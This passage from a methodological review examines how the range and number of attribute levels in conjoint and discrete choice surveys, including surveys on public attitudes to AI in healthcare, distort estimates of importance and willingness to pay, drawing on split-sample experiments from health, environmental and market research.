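Estimates of how much people value each unit of an attribute stay the same across different ranges only if two conditions hold. First, respondents' preferences must not change when they see different levels. They would change under range adaptation, in which people judge a level by its place within the range shown. Second, utility must be linear, meaning that every point of accuracy adds the same amount of utility and every day of waiting subtracts the same amount.

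The Chinese survey allows a check on linearity. Each of the four 10-point steps in accuracy adds between 56 and 62 units of utility, so accuracy is close to linear between 60 and 100 percent. Expense is not. Raising the price from ¥0 to ¥100 costs 16 units, but raising it from ¥150 to ¥250 costs 76. The value of ten extra points of accuracy, which average 59 units, therefore depends on which prices the researcher uses:

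| Prices used | Utility lost per yuan | Value of 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ¥0 to ¥250 | 0.52 | ¥113 |
| ¥0 to ¥100 | 0.16 | ¥376 |
| ¥150 to ¥250 | 0.76 | ¥77 |

The ¥376 estimate is especially doubtful, because the fall in utility over the first ¥100 is small enough to be due to chance and ¥376 is far above any price in the survey. Still, a team that tested only low prices could have reported a willingness to pay almost five times as high as a team that tested only high prices, even if both teams' respondents had the same preferences.

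Pearce and colleagues treated accuracy and waiting time as linear, so their published weights cannot show whether respondents minded the second day of waiting more or less than the fourteenth.

### Answers outside the range

Several of the Australian estimates lie outside the range of levels respondents saw. Pearce and colleagues' trade-off rates imply that women would need their results 10 days sooner to accept AI in place of one of the two human readers, 21 days sooner to accept AI as triage, and 39 days sooner to accept AI alone.

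Waits in the survey differed by up to 12 days, so the 10 days are within its range but the 21 days are not. The current wait for scan results is also only about two weeks, so it could not be shortened by 21 days.

Pearce and colleagues reasonably read the large figures as signs of strong aversion. Cutting the wait from 14 days to 2 adds only 0.36, well short of the 0.628 that triage subtracts. The data therefore support the claim that, for the average respondent, no wait offered in the survey would make up for triage, but they don't support 21 days as a precise measure of that aversion.

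Ownership raises a similar problem in the other direction. On the published weights, women would wait an extra 28 days to have a government-owned, non-profit algorithm instead of one owned by an international company. Their total wait to find out whether a scan shows signs of cancer would rise from the current two weeks to six. If each day beyond the second week counted twice as heavily against an option as an earlier day (0.060 instead of 0.030), women would accept only 14 extra days. Both possibilities are consistent with the survey data, because the longest wait in the survey was 14 days.

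Pearce and colleagues also extrapolate when they predict that women who had been screened before would be 21.9 percent less likely to take part if AI were introduced at its current accuracy than if it were introduced only after outperforming all radiologists. They set current accuracy at 62, based on a comparison with 101 radiologists published in 2019, but the lowest level in the survey was 75. Of the 38 points between 62 and 100, 13 are outside the survey's range, so about a third of the difference in utility behind the forecast comes from levels no respondent judged. The real drop could be larger if women react more sharply to AI that beats few radiologists, or smaller if they barely distinguish 62 from 75. Newer systems may also be better than the 2019 figure implies, which could bring the forecast back inside the range.

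### Why average effects depend on the options shown

Political scientists can report average marginal component effects instead of importance scores, but these effects depend on the mix of other attributes in the survey, which may differ from the real-world mix.

Suppose a doctor's check raises a tool's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points if the tool is 80 percent accurate, but by only 4 points if it is 95 percent accurate. If half the tools in the survey have each accuracy, the average effect is

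0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10 points

If nine in ten tools on the market are 95 percent accurate, the average for the market is

0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.2 points

The two averages differ only because the value of the check depends on accuracy (an interaction) and the survey's mix of accuracy levels differs from the market's. Without an interaction, any mix would give the same average.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022), in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, reviewed conjoint studies in political science journals from 2014 to 2018. In 88 percent of them, the researchers showed all levels of each attribute equally often. In fewer than 4 percent, the researchers gave a theoretical reason in the main text for how often each level appeared.

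De la Cuesta and colleagues tested whether the mix of characteristics matters by reanalyzing an experiment in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of American political candidates. The experiment's equal mix had produced many unusual politicians. Two thirds of the Republicans were neutral or pro-choice on abortion, compared with 3 of the 296 Republicans then in Congress. With this mix, being a woman had almost no effect on a congressional candidate's support (−0.09 points). When the reanalysis used the characteristics of real members of Congress, being a woman raised support by 5.7 points for candidates resembling Democrats and lowered it by 2.0 points for those resembling Republicans. The effect for presidential candidates hardly changed, because it depended little on their other characteristics.

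These estimates come from simulated surveys based on a model of the original answers, so their exact size depends on the model. Directly reweighting the original data gave similar but less precise results.

A separate criticism concerns what the average means. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the average marginal component effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, a set of conference slides, reproduces one of their examples, with five voters who rank four candidates:

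| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Republican man | Democratic woman |
| 2 | Republican woman | Republican woman |
| 3 | Democratic man | Democratic man |
| 4 | Democratic woman | Republican man |

Three of the five voters choose by party first, and choose a man over a woman when both candidates belong to the same party. The other two always choose a woman over a man. If every pairing is equally likely and a coin toss decides between identical candidates, being a woman lowers a candidate's chance of support by 25 percentage points among the first three voters and raises it by 50 points among the other two. The average effect is (3 × −25 + 2 × 50) / 5 = +5 points in favor of women.

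If the survey instead shows only Republicans, gender decides every contest between different candidates, so its effect is −50 points for the first three voters and +50 for the others. The average becomes −10 points, so its sign changes even though all five voters keep the same rankings.

The average effect is still useful for predicting vote shares, because people are more likely to change their votes over attributes they care about. But it combines the direction of preferences with their strength, so it shouldn't be reported as the share of people who want something. For example, a positive effect for human oversight of AI could come from a minority who care about it intensely.

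De la Cuesta and colleagues propose showing options in realistic proportions. If researchers know how often each combination of levels occurs, they can draw options at those rates. If they know only how common each level is, they can draw the attributes separately, provided that no interaction involves three or more attributes. They can also reweight the data after a survey, but the estimates are less precise. For Democratic candidates of both kinds, the simulated survey with realistic profiles gave a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 3.7 points for the effect of being a woman, while reweighting the existing data gave −0.2 to 5.9.

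AI often has no stable market to copy, because products change quickly and some of the systems in these surveys do not exist yet. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend that researchers then calculate the effect under several plausible mixes of levels and see whether it changes. Some results should change little. In the hiring survey by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, the value of an appeal hardly varied with the error rate, so a different mix of the error rates shown would barely alter the average value of an appeal.

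Reweighting works only for levels in the survey, so it cannot show how much explanation or human responsibility the Danes and Singaporeans would give up to avoid an AI that performs worse than a doctor.

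## Experiments that change the range of levels

The recalculated rankings for the Australian breast-screening survey assume that each point of accuracy is worth 0.022 whether respondents see accuracy levels from 75 to 100 or from 50 to 100. That would be false if people judged a level by its place within the range shown, which is called range adaptation. Researchers can test for range adaptation with a split-sample experiment, in which they randomly assign respondents to different versions of the same survey.

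### Two predictions

Suppose researchers repeated the Australian survey and doubled the accuracy range from 25 points to 50. If respondents judge accuracy in absolute terms, the weight stays at 0.022 and the best-to-worst difference doubles. If they adapt completely, the distance from worst to best matters as much to them as before, so each point counts half as much:

| | Accuracy from 75 to 100 | 50 to 100, absolute judgement | 50 to 100, complete adaptation |
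|---|---|---|---|
| Weight per point | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| Best-to-worst difference | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| Importance score | 17.4% | 29.6% | 17.4% |
| Days of waiting per point | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.37 |

If respondents adapted completely to the range of levels, importance scores would be the same in both surveys, but the trade-off rate between accuracy and waiting would halve. This would reverse the usual advice.

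Even partial adaptation could change a ranking. With the wide range, accuracy overtakes ownership only if its weight is above 0.840 / 50 = 0.0168, so a fall of 24 percent in that weight would keep accuracy in third place. Adaptation would also affect the scores recalculated without "AI alone", because the respondents had seen that level. If "AI alone" made triage look mild by comparison, the role of AI would score higher than the recalculated 23.8 percent in a survey that never included "AI alone".

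The effect is reversed for prices. Willingness to pay for an attribute is its weight divided by the price weight, so if doubling the price range halves the price weight, willingness to pay for every other attribute doubles.

### Place in the range, or just low, medium and high

In the 1960s the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain how people decide whether something is, say, small or large. In this theory a judgement is a weighted average of two numbers between 0 and 1:

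judgement = *w* × range value + (1 − *w*) × frequency value

The range value is an item's position between the lowest and highest items shown. An AI that outperforms 90 percent of radiologists has a range value of (90 − 75) / 25 = 0.6 if the survey runs from 75 to 100, and (90 − 50) / 50 = 0.8 if it runs from 50 to 100. Doubling the range therefore shrinks the step from 90 to 100 from 0.4 to 0.2, so complete adaptation halves the weight. The frequency value is the share of the other items that rank lower, so it depends on the number and spacing of the levels. Verlegh and colleagues compared the effects of range and number of levels in marketing research.

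Parducci's theory, though, is about judgements rather than trade-offs. Someone might call the same AI "fairly good" in one survey and "very good" in another, yet accept the same extra wait for it in both.

Sorting prices into rough categories would have similar effects. In a 2006 conference paper, *How Does Price Matter in Healthcare Stated-Choice Surveys?*, F. Reed Johnson suggested that people with health insurance may ignore the prices in a survey, discount them because they usually pay only a fraction, or recode them as "low", "medium" and "high". People who recode prices this way treat the steps between categories as equal, whatever the actual prices are.

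Suppose an experiment prices an AI tool at £10, £50 or £200, and each step up lowers the tool's utility by 0.4. An explanation that adds 0.4 is then worth £40 if the analyst uses the lower two prices and £150 with the upper two. If another team doubles all three prices, people who recode them as low, medium and high will make the same choices, and the explanation will seem worth £80 or £300.

Johnson, Mohamed and colleagues (2011), in *How does cost matter in health‐care discrete‐choice experiments?*, looked for this in five health surveys. Economists normally assume that each extra dollar of cost matters equally when costs are a small part of income, but the survey answers were often inconsistent with that assumption. Johnson and colleagues suggest that respondents may have recoded, ignored or discounted prices, any of which could make estimates of willingness to pay misleading. They infer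 recoding from the pattern of answers and add that it may also distort trade-offs between other numerical attributes.

Recoding is hard to detect when levels are evenly spaced. In Liu and colleagues' Chinese survey, the value respondents placed on accuracy rose almost linearly. They could have produced this pattern by carefully judging each level in absolute terms, or by seeing only five ranks from "lowest" to "highest" and treating the steps as equal. Uneven levels, such as 60, 65, 80 and 100 percent, would distinguish the two explanations.

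### Early tests in health

Ryan and Wordsworth (2000), in *Sensitivity of Willingness to Pay Estimates to the Level of Attributes*, gave two groups of women in Tayside, Scotland, different surveys about cervical screening. The levels of three of the six attributes differed between the surveys, including price, which was £2, £8, £20 or £35 in one version and £7, £30, £40 or £60 in the other.

The preference weights of five of the six attributes did not differ significantly between the groups, but four of the five willingness-to-pay estimates did. Both results can hold because each estimate is one attribute's weight divided by the price weight, so any shift in the price weight changes all five. Ryan and Wordsworth thought the differences might not matter for policy, and the value of whole bundles of attributes did not differ significantly. Because three attributes changed at once, the experiment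 cannot isolate the effect of the price range.

Whynes, Wolstenholme and Frew (2004) compared two payment scales, on which people mark the most they would pay. One scale ended at £100 and the other at £1,000. *An alternative approach for eliciting willingness-to-pay* cites their study as evidence of range bias, meaning that the amounts people state depend on the amounts they see. Some of any difference between the scales may not be bias, because someone willing to pay £300 cannot say so on a scale that ends at £100. The size of the effect may also not carry over to choice experiments, which ask people to accept or reject prices rather than name a value.

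### A fourfold change in Poland

Zawadzki, Andersson and colleagues (2026) report a much cleaner test in *Behavioral Biases in Stated Preference Valuation of Mortality Risk Reductions*. In March 2023 they surveyed 1,299 Poles about a fictional drug that prevents deaths from heart and circulatory disease. In each of 12 questions, respondents chose between two versions of the drug and no drug. The versions differed only in yearly cost and in whether they prevented one, two or four deaths per 1,000 people over ten years.

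The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three price ranges, each with six evenly spaced prices: 50 to 300 zloty, 100 to 600 or 200 to 1,200. Every price in the top range was four times its counterpart in the bottom range. Both recoding and judgement by place in the range therefore predict that willingness to pay will quadruple from the bottom range to the top.

Zawadzki and colleagues report their results as the value of a statistical life, the total that a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. A value of 1 million zloty means that each person would pay 100 zloty a year for ten years to prevent one more death per 1,000 people. The table gives the estimates in millions of zloty, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

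| | 50 to 300 zloty | 100 to 600 zloty | 200 to 1,200 zloty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 416 | 433 | 450 |
| Based on preventing two deaths instead of one | 1.02 (0.73 to 1.38) | 0.91 (0.58 to 1.30) | 1.13 (0.67 to 1.72) |
| Based on preventing four deaths instead of one | 0.76 (0.57 to 1.00) | 0.76 (0.52 to 1.05) | 0.86 (0.55 to 1.24) |
| Complete adaptation, two deaths instead of one | 1.02 | 2.04 | 4.09 |

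The last row shows the estimate from the lowest price range multiplied by two and by four. The actual estimates vary much less. For the same reduction in deaths, the largest gap is 25 percent, between the middle and highest price ranges. The estimate from the highest range is only 11 or 12 percent above the one from the lowest. None of these differences is statistically significant.

The results rule out complete adaptation but not a moderate effect. Based on the published standard errors, the change between the lowest and highest ranges could be anywhere from a fall of about 50 percent to a rise of about 70 percent. Zawadzki and colleagues warn that officials often use the average and ignore the interval, so a difference that could be due to chance may still affect a decision.

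The preference weights also changed more than the final values suggest. Between the lowest and highest price ranges, the median price weight fell by 57 percent, and the two weights for preventing deaths fell by 23 and 29 percent. Complete adaptation to price would have cut the price weight by 75 percent and left the other weights unchanged. Noisier answers would have lowered all the weights by the same proportion. The pattern looks like a mixture of noise and partial adaptation.

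The falls are smaller, about 30 percent for price and 20 percent for preventing deaths, in a second model that pools the groups and adjusts for characteristics such as age, health and income. Respondents differed greatly in how much they cared about price, so estimates of adaptation depend on how the analyst summarises their preferences.

After the choices, respondents said in their own words how much they would pay to prevent one death per 1,000. The averages were 356, 361 and 416 zloty in the low, middle and high groups, again without a significant difference. The price range in the choices therefore had little lasting influence. But just before this question, everyone had said yes or no to two further prices, which may have weakened their memory of the earlier ones.

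This survey may also have encouraged absolute judgement. It had only two attributes, showed the risk of death as black squares on a grid of 1,000, and included three questions to check that respondents understood the risk. A typical AI survey has six attributes and gives respondents less help understanding each one.

### Rivers, power cuts and rice

Most other tests come from environmental economics. In *Revisiting cost vector effects in discrete choice experiments*, Glenk, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2019) found only seven earlier split-sample studies of price levels, and the results of those studies were mixed.

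The best-known null result is by Hanley, Adamowicz and Wright (2005), who asked people in Britain about improving the health of rivers. One group saw prices from £2 to £24 and the other saw prices about a third as high. Willingness to pay did not differ significantly once the researchers allowed for differences in how consistently people answered, but the estimated benefit was 45 percent lower in the group with low prices. If people had adapted completely to the prices they saw, it would have been 67 percent lower, so the estimate is closer to complete adaptation than to none. Hanley and colleagues noted that a gap this large could reverse the result of a cost-benefit analysis. Their study is better described as inconclusive than as evidence that the range doesn't matter.

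Carlsson and Martinsson (2008) studied what Swedish households would pay for fewer power cuts. They added 200 kronor to every price shown to one group, which left the range at 250 kronor and the gaps between prices unchanged. A person who judged prices only by their place in the range would have answered both surveys the same way. But willingness to pay was significantly higher in the group with higher prices, so something other than range adaptation must have caused the difference.

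Mørkbak and colleagues (2010) raised only the highest of six prices for a consumer good, from 80 to 120 Danish kroner, and willingness to pay for its features rose by up to 68 percent.

Kragt and Bennett (2009) found in *What's Appropriate?* that higher costs significantly raised willingness to pay for one of three environmental attributes in a survey about managing a Tasmanian river catchment. Kragt (2013) reported that people in an Australian catchment survey chose options at each step of the price scale about equally often, however high the prices were. Recoding would produce this pattern, yet willingness to pay rose significantly for only one attribute.

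The effect can persist in real purchases. Su and colleagues (2017) had people choose between types of rice with real money at stake, and those who saw prices twice as high were willing to pay significantly more.

The table compares these results with the rise that complete adaptation predicts, which is the ratio of the wider range to the narrower one, minus one:

| Study | Price range | Predicted rise in willingness to pay | Reported result |
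|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and Wordsworth, cervical screening | £33 and £53 | 61% | Four of five values differed |
| Hanley and colleagues, rivers | £7.33 and £22 | 200% | About 80% higher, not significant |
| Carlsson and Martinsson, power cuts | 250 kronor in both | None | Significantly higher |
| Mørkbak and colleagues, consumer good | 60 and 100 kroner | 67% | Up to 68% higher |
| Kragt, river catchment | A$370 and A$550 | 49% | Significantly higher for one attribute |
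| Su and colleagues, rice | $0.20 and $0.40 | 100% | Significantly higher |
| Zawadzki and colleagues, heart drug | 250 and 1,000 zloty | 300% | 11 to 12% higher, not significant |

Higher prices tend to raise willingness to pay, but not at a constant rate that an analyst could use to correct a survey. The Polish study has the largest change in range and the smallest reported effect.

Glenk and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 1,795 people in Scotland. Respondents chose between no further action and two plans to restore peatland. The highest yearly tax was £150, £250 or £400, depending on the group. The lowest was £10 in every group, so the step from no tax to the lowest tax was the same for everyone.

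The researchers looked for simple rules, such as always choosing the cheapest plan, and found that the price range affected how many people followed them. After they accounted for a rule of this kind, higher prices led to higher willingness to pay. More recently, Ahtiainen and colleagues (2023) found that price levels still affect willingness to pay when the option of no change also costs money.

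### Why higher prices can raise willingness to pay

Few people have thought about what a restored peatland is worth to them. Glenk and colleagues argue that people who haven't may have a range of acceptable prices in mind and take the survey's prices as a hint about what is reasonable. This anchoring could explain the Swedish result, where the prices moved up but the range did not widen. Implausible prices may not work as anchors. Sugden and colleagues (2013) found an anchoring effect only when people could believe the anchor was a real price for the good.

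A minority of respondents can also produce the effect, even if the rest judge prices as before. Some people accept the highest price whatever it is, perhaps because they want to support a good cause or assume that expensive means better. Suppose a fifth of respondents do this and the analyst assumes they would really pay that price. Raising the top price from £100 to £200 then adds £100 to the estimated value for each of them and £20 to the average across all respondents. Mørkbak and colleagues thought this habit of saying yes was probably the main reason for their result.

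Range adaptation would reduce the average price weight when the price range widens, but other effects can increase it. If each extra pound is a greater sacrifice than the last, a survey with high prices will produce a larger price weight and a lower estimate of willingness to pay. A wider range can also make respondents attend more to an attribute. Cameron and DeShazo (2010) modelled this effect and found evidence for it. If respondents ignore small price differences but notice large ones, widening the range will increase the average price weight. When an experiment shows no overall change, several effects may therefore be cancelling each other out.

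Börger and colleagues (2025) found that two reminders both reduced the influence of the price levels. One told respondents that they could choose to pay nothing, and the other was a "cheap talk" script, a short warning about common errors in surveys.

Glenk et al. (2024) propose checking after the survey that average willingness to pay for the most attractive combination of attributes does not exceed a limit based on the highest price shown. This can catch values far outside the price range but not adaptation within it, because an estimate can double and still be below the limit.

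### Attributes other than price

There is much less evidence about attributes such as risk, quality and accuracy than about cost. Ryan and Wordsworth changed the levels of two attributes besides cost, but changed all three at once. Glenk and colleagues mention one study, by Luisetti and colleagues (2011), in which people responded more to the relative than to the absolute levels of an attribute other than cost.

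The Polish survey provides indirect evidence, because its levels for deaths prevented (one, two and four) were unevenly spaced. If people value each death prevented equally, going from one to four should be worth three times as much to them as going from one to two. If they recode the levels as low, medium and high, it should be worth only twice as much. The ratios in the three groups were 2.2, 2.5 and 2.3, somewhat closer to the recoding prediction. But people may also value the first deaths prevented more than later ones, and the ratio did not differ significantly from three at the 5 percent level in any group.

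In *Severity‑Stratified Discrete Choice Experiment Designs for Health State Evaluations*, Lim, Jonker and colleagues (2018) kept the levels the same but changed how often respondents saw severe combinations of them. The 3,122 Dutch respondents compared health states described by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, each with five levels from no problems to extreme problems. On the scale that health economists use, full health is worth 1, being dead is worth 0, and states worse than death have negative values.

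Each respondent answered questions in one of three formats. For each format, the researchers compared letting software pick the most statistically efficient set of questions with requiring the set to cover the whole range from mild to severe.

The results differed substantially only in the format where people chose between ten years in poor health and a shorter life in full health. Without a requirement for full coverage, the software selected mostly mild states for this format, and only 17 percent of the selected states were as bad as death or worse. With full coverage, 39 percent were, and the estimated value of the worst possible state rose from −1.64 (95 percent interval −1.93 to −1.38) to −1.11 (−1.37 to −0.89). In the format that compared poor health with immediate death, the values were almost identical, at −0.40 and −0.41.

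Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to extrapolation with an inaccurate model, and their predictions support this. For choices between a severe state and a shorter life in full health, the model based mostly on mild states underestimated the other group's rate of choosing the severe state by 5.6 percentage points. In the reverse test, the model with full coverage was off by only 0.3 points. The experiment therefore shows that a survey can include every level of every attribute and still produce wrong estimates for the worst combinations because respondents rarely saw them. It does not show that people judged severity by its place in a range.

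### How far this applies to AI

None of these experiments was about AI. The price results are the easiest to apply to AI surveys, because many include a price and few people know what an AI system should cost. Suppose the Australian public survey on radiation therapy had used a price range twice as wide and valued AI that assists clinicians at US$110 instead of US$79. The higher value would not show that Australians cared more about clinicians, because price levels alone have produced much larger differences.

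The protocol *Stakeholder preferences on digital health in Germany* describes a planned survey in which half the participants will see a top monthly cost €10 higher than in the standard version. Such a small change may not reveal much unless the standard prices are low.

The range of levels may affect preferences less for accuracy than for price when researchers express accuracy as the share of correct diagnoses. People know that the maximum is 100 percent, and a survey can state how accurate doctors are, whereas a price has no natural upper limit. An unfamiliar measure such as "better than 75 percent of radiologists" is harder to judge on its own, so people may rely more on the other levels they see. No experiment described here has tested these ideas.

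When levels are described in words, researchers cannot separate the two kinds of judgement. The performance levels in the Danish survey were so vague that respondents could judge little except their order. Adding the level "much worse than a physician" might have made "somewhat better" seem a greater achievement, or a minor difference compared with the danger of a bad system. The evidence on price ranges does not show which effect is more likely.

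Researchers could directly test how the range affects the weight people give accuracy by showing half their respondents a range of 75 to 100 and the other half 50 to 100. They would need a large sample. In the Australian survey of 802 people, the standard error of the accuracy weight was about 0.002 per point. If that sample were split in two, the standard error of the difference between the halves would be roughly 0.004. The test would probably detect complete adaptation, which would lower the weight by 0.011. It would usually miss a drop of a quarter, even though that would be enough to keep accuracy behind ownership. The researchers would also have to compare accuracy with another attribute, such as waiting time, to check that the wider range had not just made the answers noisier, and that comparison would add uncertainty.

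## Experiments that change the number of levels

After researchers fix an attribute's range, they must decide how many levels to show within it. The invented survey about skin-checking tools could offer waits of only 1 and 6 days, or of every whole number of days from 1 to 6. People with settled preferences should put the same value on the difference between 1 and 6 days in both versions. But an attribute's measured importance often rises when researchers add intermediate levels without changing the range. Market researchers call this the number-of-levels effect.

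### Jobs, refrigerators and televisions

Imran Currim, Charles Weinberg and Dick Wittink drew attention to the number-of-levels effect in a 1981 study of subscriptions to performing arts events. In *Comparing Derived Importance Weights Across Attributes*, Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Nutter (1982) tested it by having business students rank hypothetical summer jobs. The number of levels varied at random between groups and substantially affected the importance scores.

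In a 1991 study of refrigerators, Wittink and colleagues asked people to rate complete product descriptions. The importance of energy cost more than doubled when the researchers added two levels between the original two. The effects were smaller in a 1992 experiment with notebook computers.

The best-known benchmark comes from an experiment that Verlegh and colleagues published in 2002. They randomly assigned people to one of three surveys about colour televisions, which respondents rated on a nine-point scale. Wittink and P. B. Seetharaman give the importance scores in a conference volume from Sawtooth Software (1999), a company that sells software for conjoint surveys:

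| Attribute | Survey A | Survey B | Survey C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $325 or $550: **17%** | $325, $400, $475 or $550: **26%** | $400 or $475: **8%** |
| Warranty | Four levels, 0.5 to 5 years: **21%** | 0.5 or 5 years: **13%** | Four levels, 0.5 to 5 years: **20%** |
| Screen size | 20 or 24 inches: **7%** | 20 or 24 inches: **7%** | 16 or 28 inches: **14%** |

Adding two intermediate prices raised the importance of price by 9 points (from survey A to B). Tripling the price range also raised it by 9 points (from survey C to A).

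Adding two prices for the sake of detail would have changed the result as much as tripling the price difference. This comparison is slightly less striking than it sounds, because respondents seem to have partly adapted to the range. If they had valued every dollar and every inch equally in all three surveys, price would have risen from 8 to about 22 percent between surveys C and A, but it rose only to 17.

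### Rankings and evenly spread ratings

Part of the effect is simple arithmetic when people rank options. Suppose a respondent cares above all about the accuracy of a skin-checking tool and uses waiting time only to break ties. With two levels of each, the respondent ranks four tools, and the analyst gives the best one 4 points and the worst one 1:

| | 1 day | 6 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
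| 95% accurate | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 80% accurate | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Average | 3 | 2 | |

The best-to-worst difference is 2 for accuracy and 1 for waiting, so waiting has an importance score of 1/3, or 33 percent. If the survey also includes a wait of three days, there are six tools to rank:

| | 1 day | 3 days | 6 days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% accurate | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 80% accurate | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
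| Average | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | |

The differences are now 3 and 2, so waiting scores 2/5, or 40 percent. With four waiting times, it would score 43 percent. The respondent still uses waiting only to break ties, but each added level widens the gap in rank between the shortest and longest waits.

Ratings can avoid this problem, because a respondent can rate the new tools between the old ones and leave the old ratings unchanged. Wittink, Krishnamurthi and Reibstein (1990), in *The Effect of Differences in the Number of Attribute Levels*, were therefore surprised to find the effect equally strong with ratings. Verlegh and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that people use a rating scale much like a ranking and spread their answers evenly over it. In their study, the range affected all five measures of importance, but the number of levels affected only two.

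If the number-of-levels effect arose only because people spread their answers over a rating scale, it should be weaker in choice experiments, which have no such scale, than in rating studies.

### Attention to unfamiliar levels

Extra levels may also attract attention to an attribute. De Wilde, Cooke and Janiszewski (2008), in *Attentional Contrast During Sequential Judgments*, propose that people notice whatever they have seen less often. If a survey shows each respondent 24 AI tools and the levels appear equally often, each level of a two-level attribute appears 12 times and each level of a six-level attribute only four times. The levels of the six-level attribute keep looking new, so that attribute gets more attention and more weight.

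On this account, the effect depends on whether an attribute has more levels than the others. De Wilde and colleagues tested this in three experiments in which people stated the most they would pay for a product. In the first, the effect appeared only when one attribute had more levels than the other. In the second, both attributes had the same number of levels, and one gained importance when the researchers made its levels less familiar. In the third, one attribute had fewer levels than the other, and it gained importance when the researchers made its levels less familiar.

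The third result is strong evidence for the attention explanation, because evenly spread answers would have favored the attribute with more levels. It doesn't show how much of the effect in other studies comes from attention.

De Wilde and colleagues also point out that every earlier published demonstration had changed the number of levels of at least two attributes at once. In the television experiment, price went from two levels to four between surveys A and B, while warranty went from four to two. Some of the 9 points that price gained may therefore be due to the reduction in warranty levels.

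Dick McCullough's experiment in the Sawtooth Software conference volume (2000) is harder to reconcile with the attention account. People rated online advertisements that invited them to take a survey. The reward for taking part had nine levels, such as a week in Hawaii or a letter opener, while the other two attributes had two levels each. The reward accounted for 82 percent of total importance in the group that saw all nine levels, and 83 percent in the group that saw only the rewards they had named as best and worst. In a stricter analysis, limited to people whose ratings exactly matched the best and worst rewards they had named, the reward scored almost 10 points lower with nine levels than with two.

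McCullough suggests that people may have become more sensitive to the two-level attributes because they saw those levels so often, which is the opposite of what De Wilde and colleagues propose. But the reward was so dominant that its score had little room to rise, and the stricter analysis kept only about a quarter of the people in these two groups who finished the survey.

### Noise looks like importance

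Even if respondents behave perfectly, extra levels can raise an importance score by chance. Suppose nobody cares about the color of an AI tool's logo. The true preference weight of every color is zero, but the estimates will differ slightly because the sample is limited. An analyst who subtracts the lowest estimate from the highest will always get a positive number, and that number tends to be larger with more colors because each one adds another chance of an extreme estimate.

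If the estimates are independent and normally distributed with the same standard error, statisticians can calculate the average gap. The last two columns use a standard error of 0.10 and assume that the best-to-worst differences of the other attributes add up to 3.0, as they do in the invented survey:

| Number of colors | Average gap, in standard errors | Average gap | Importance score |
|---|---|---|---|
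| 2 | 1.13 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 0.17 | 5% |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.21 | 6% |
| 6 | 2.53 | 0.25 | 8% |

In practice, the problem is usually worse, because dividing the same number of answers among more levels makes each estimate less precise. With six colors, each color appears a third as often as with two, so its standard error is about √3 times as large, or 0.17. The average gap grows to 0.44 and the score to 13 percent. The doctor's check, which people do care about, would score about 15 percent in the same survey, so an attribute that nobody cares about could easily outrank it.

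A larger sample helps, since quadrupling the number of respondents halves the standard errors. Analysts can also choose which levels to compare before seeing the results, rather than picking the highest and lowest estimates afterwards. If they plan to compare 80 with 95 percent accuracy, adding levels in between gives them no extra chances to find a large gap. Fitting a straight line through the levels has a similar benefit.

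Noise is a bigger problem when researchers calculate scores for each person and then average them, because each person answers only about a dozen questions.

### Tests with choices

Wittink, William McLauchlan and Seetharaman reported an early test with choices in the conference volume from Sawtooth Software (1997). They recruited people in American shopping malls who planned to buy a personal computer within six months. About 200 people saw three levels of every attribute. Another 200 or so saw the same ranges with unequal numbers of levels. These are the importance scores for the four attributes other than brand, with the number of levels in brackets:

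| Attribute | Equal numbers of levels | Unequal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32% (3) | 29% (2) |
| Price | 28% (3) | 31% (4) |
| Processor speed | 25% (3) | 16% (2) |
| Hard drive | 16% (3) | 24% (4) |

All four scores moved in the expected direction, by an average of 6 points, and price replaced memory as the most important attribute. The kind of noise described in the previous example explains little of this, because the researchers measured each attribute between fixed end levels and averaged over respondents before calculating the scores. When they calculated scores for each respondent separately, the average shift was 7 points.

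The same people also completed an adaptive conjoint survey, a computer interview in which they rated how strongly they preferred one product to another. Here the scores moved by 4 points on average, which was enough to change the predicted winner in four of ten comparisons between computers. In one comparison, a computer had the faster processor and its rival had the larger hard drive. The survey with equal numbers of levels predicted that 51 percent would choose the faster computer, while the survey with two speeds and four hard drives predicted 37 percent.

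The researchers could check these predictions against the ten choices respondents had actually made. The predictions were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points when attributes had equal numbers of levels and 15.7 points when the numbers were unequal. This is good evidence that unequal numbers of levels distorted the results rather than revealing something about the buyers.

Marco Hoogerbrugge, in the 2000 Sawtooth Software volume, found no clear effect of the number of levels in a choice experiment with about 300 people. Attributes in the two versions of the survey had between three and nine levels. He tested six attributes using two methods of analysis, and only two of the 12 tests were statistically significant. One of those two was for an attribute that had three levels in both versions. Hoogerbrugge concluded that the effect was large when two-level attributes appeared alongside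 attributes with more levels, but questionable when every attribute had at least three.

The most direct recent evidence comes from Orme and Hewett (2023), in *Number of Levels Effect in CBC*. They surveyed 575 people about televisions and 801 about electric cars, not counting those whose answers looked random. Unlike the earlier experiments, each survey changed the number of levels of only one attribute. Television prices always ran from $500 to $1,000, and the cars' driving range from 150 to 450 miles. The importance scores are averages over three methods of calculation:

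| Number of levels | Television price | Driving range |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 49% |
| 3 | 25% | 51% |
| 4 | 35% | 50% |
| 11 | 43% | 57% |
| 21 | 38% | 56% |

Going from two levels to four raised the importance of price by 7 points but barely changed the importance of driving range. Going from 11 levels to 21 raised neither. Orme and Hewett conclude that adding levels has a much weaker effect in choice experiments than in the old rating studies, and advise researchers "to not fret so much".

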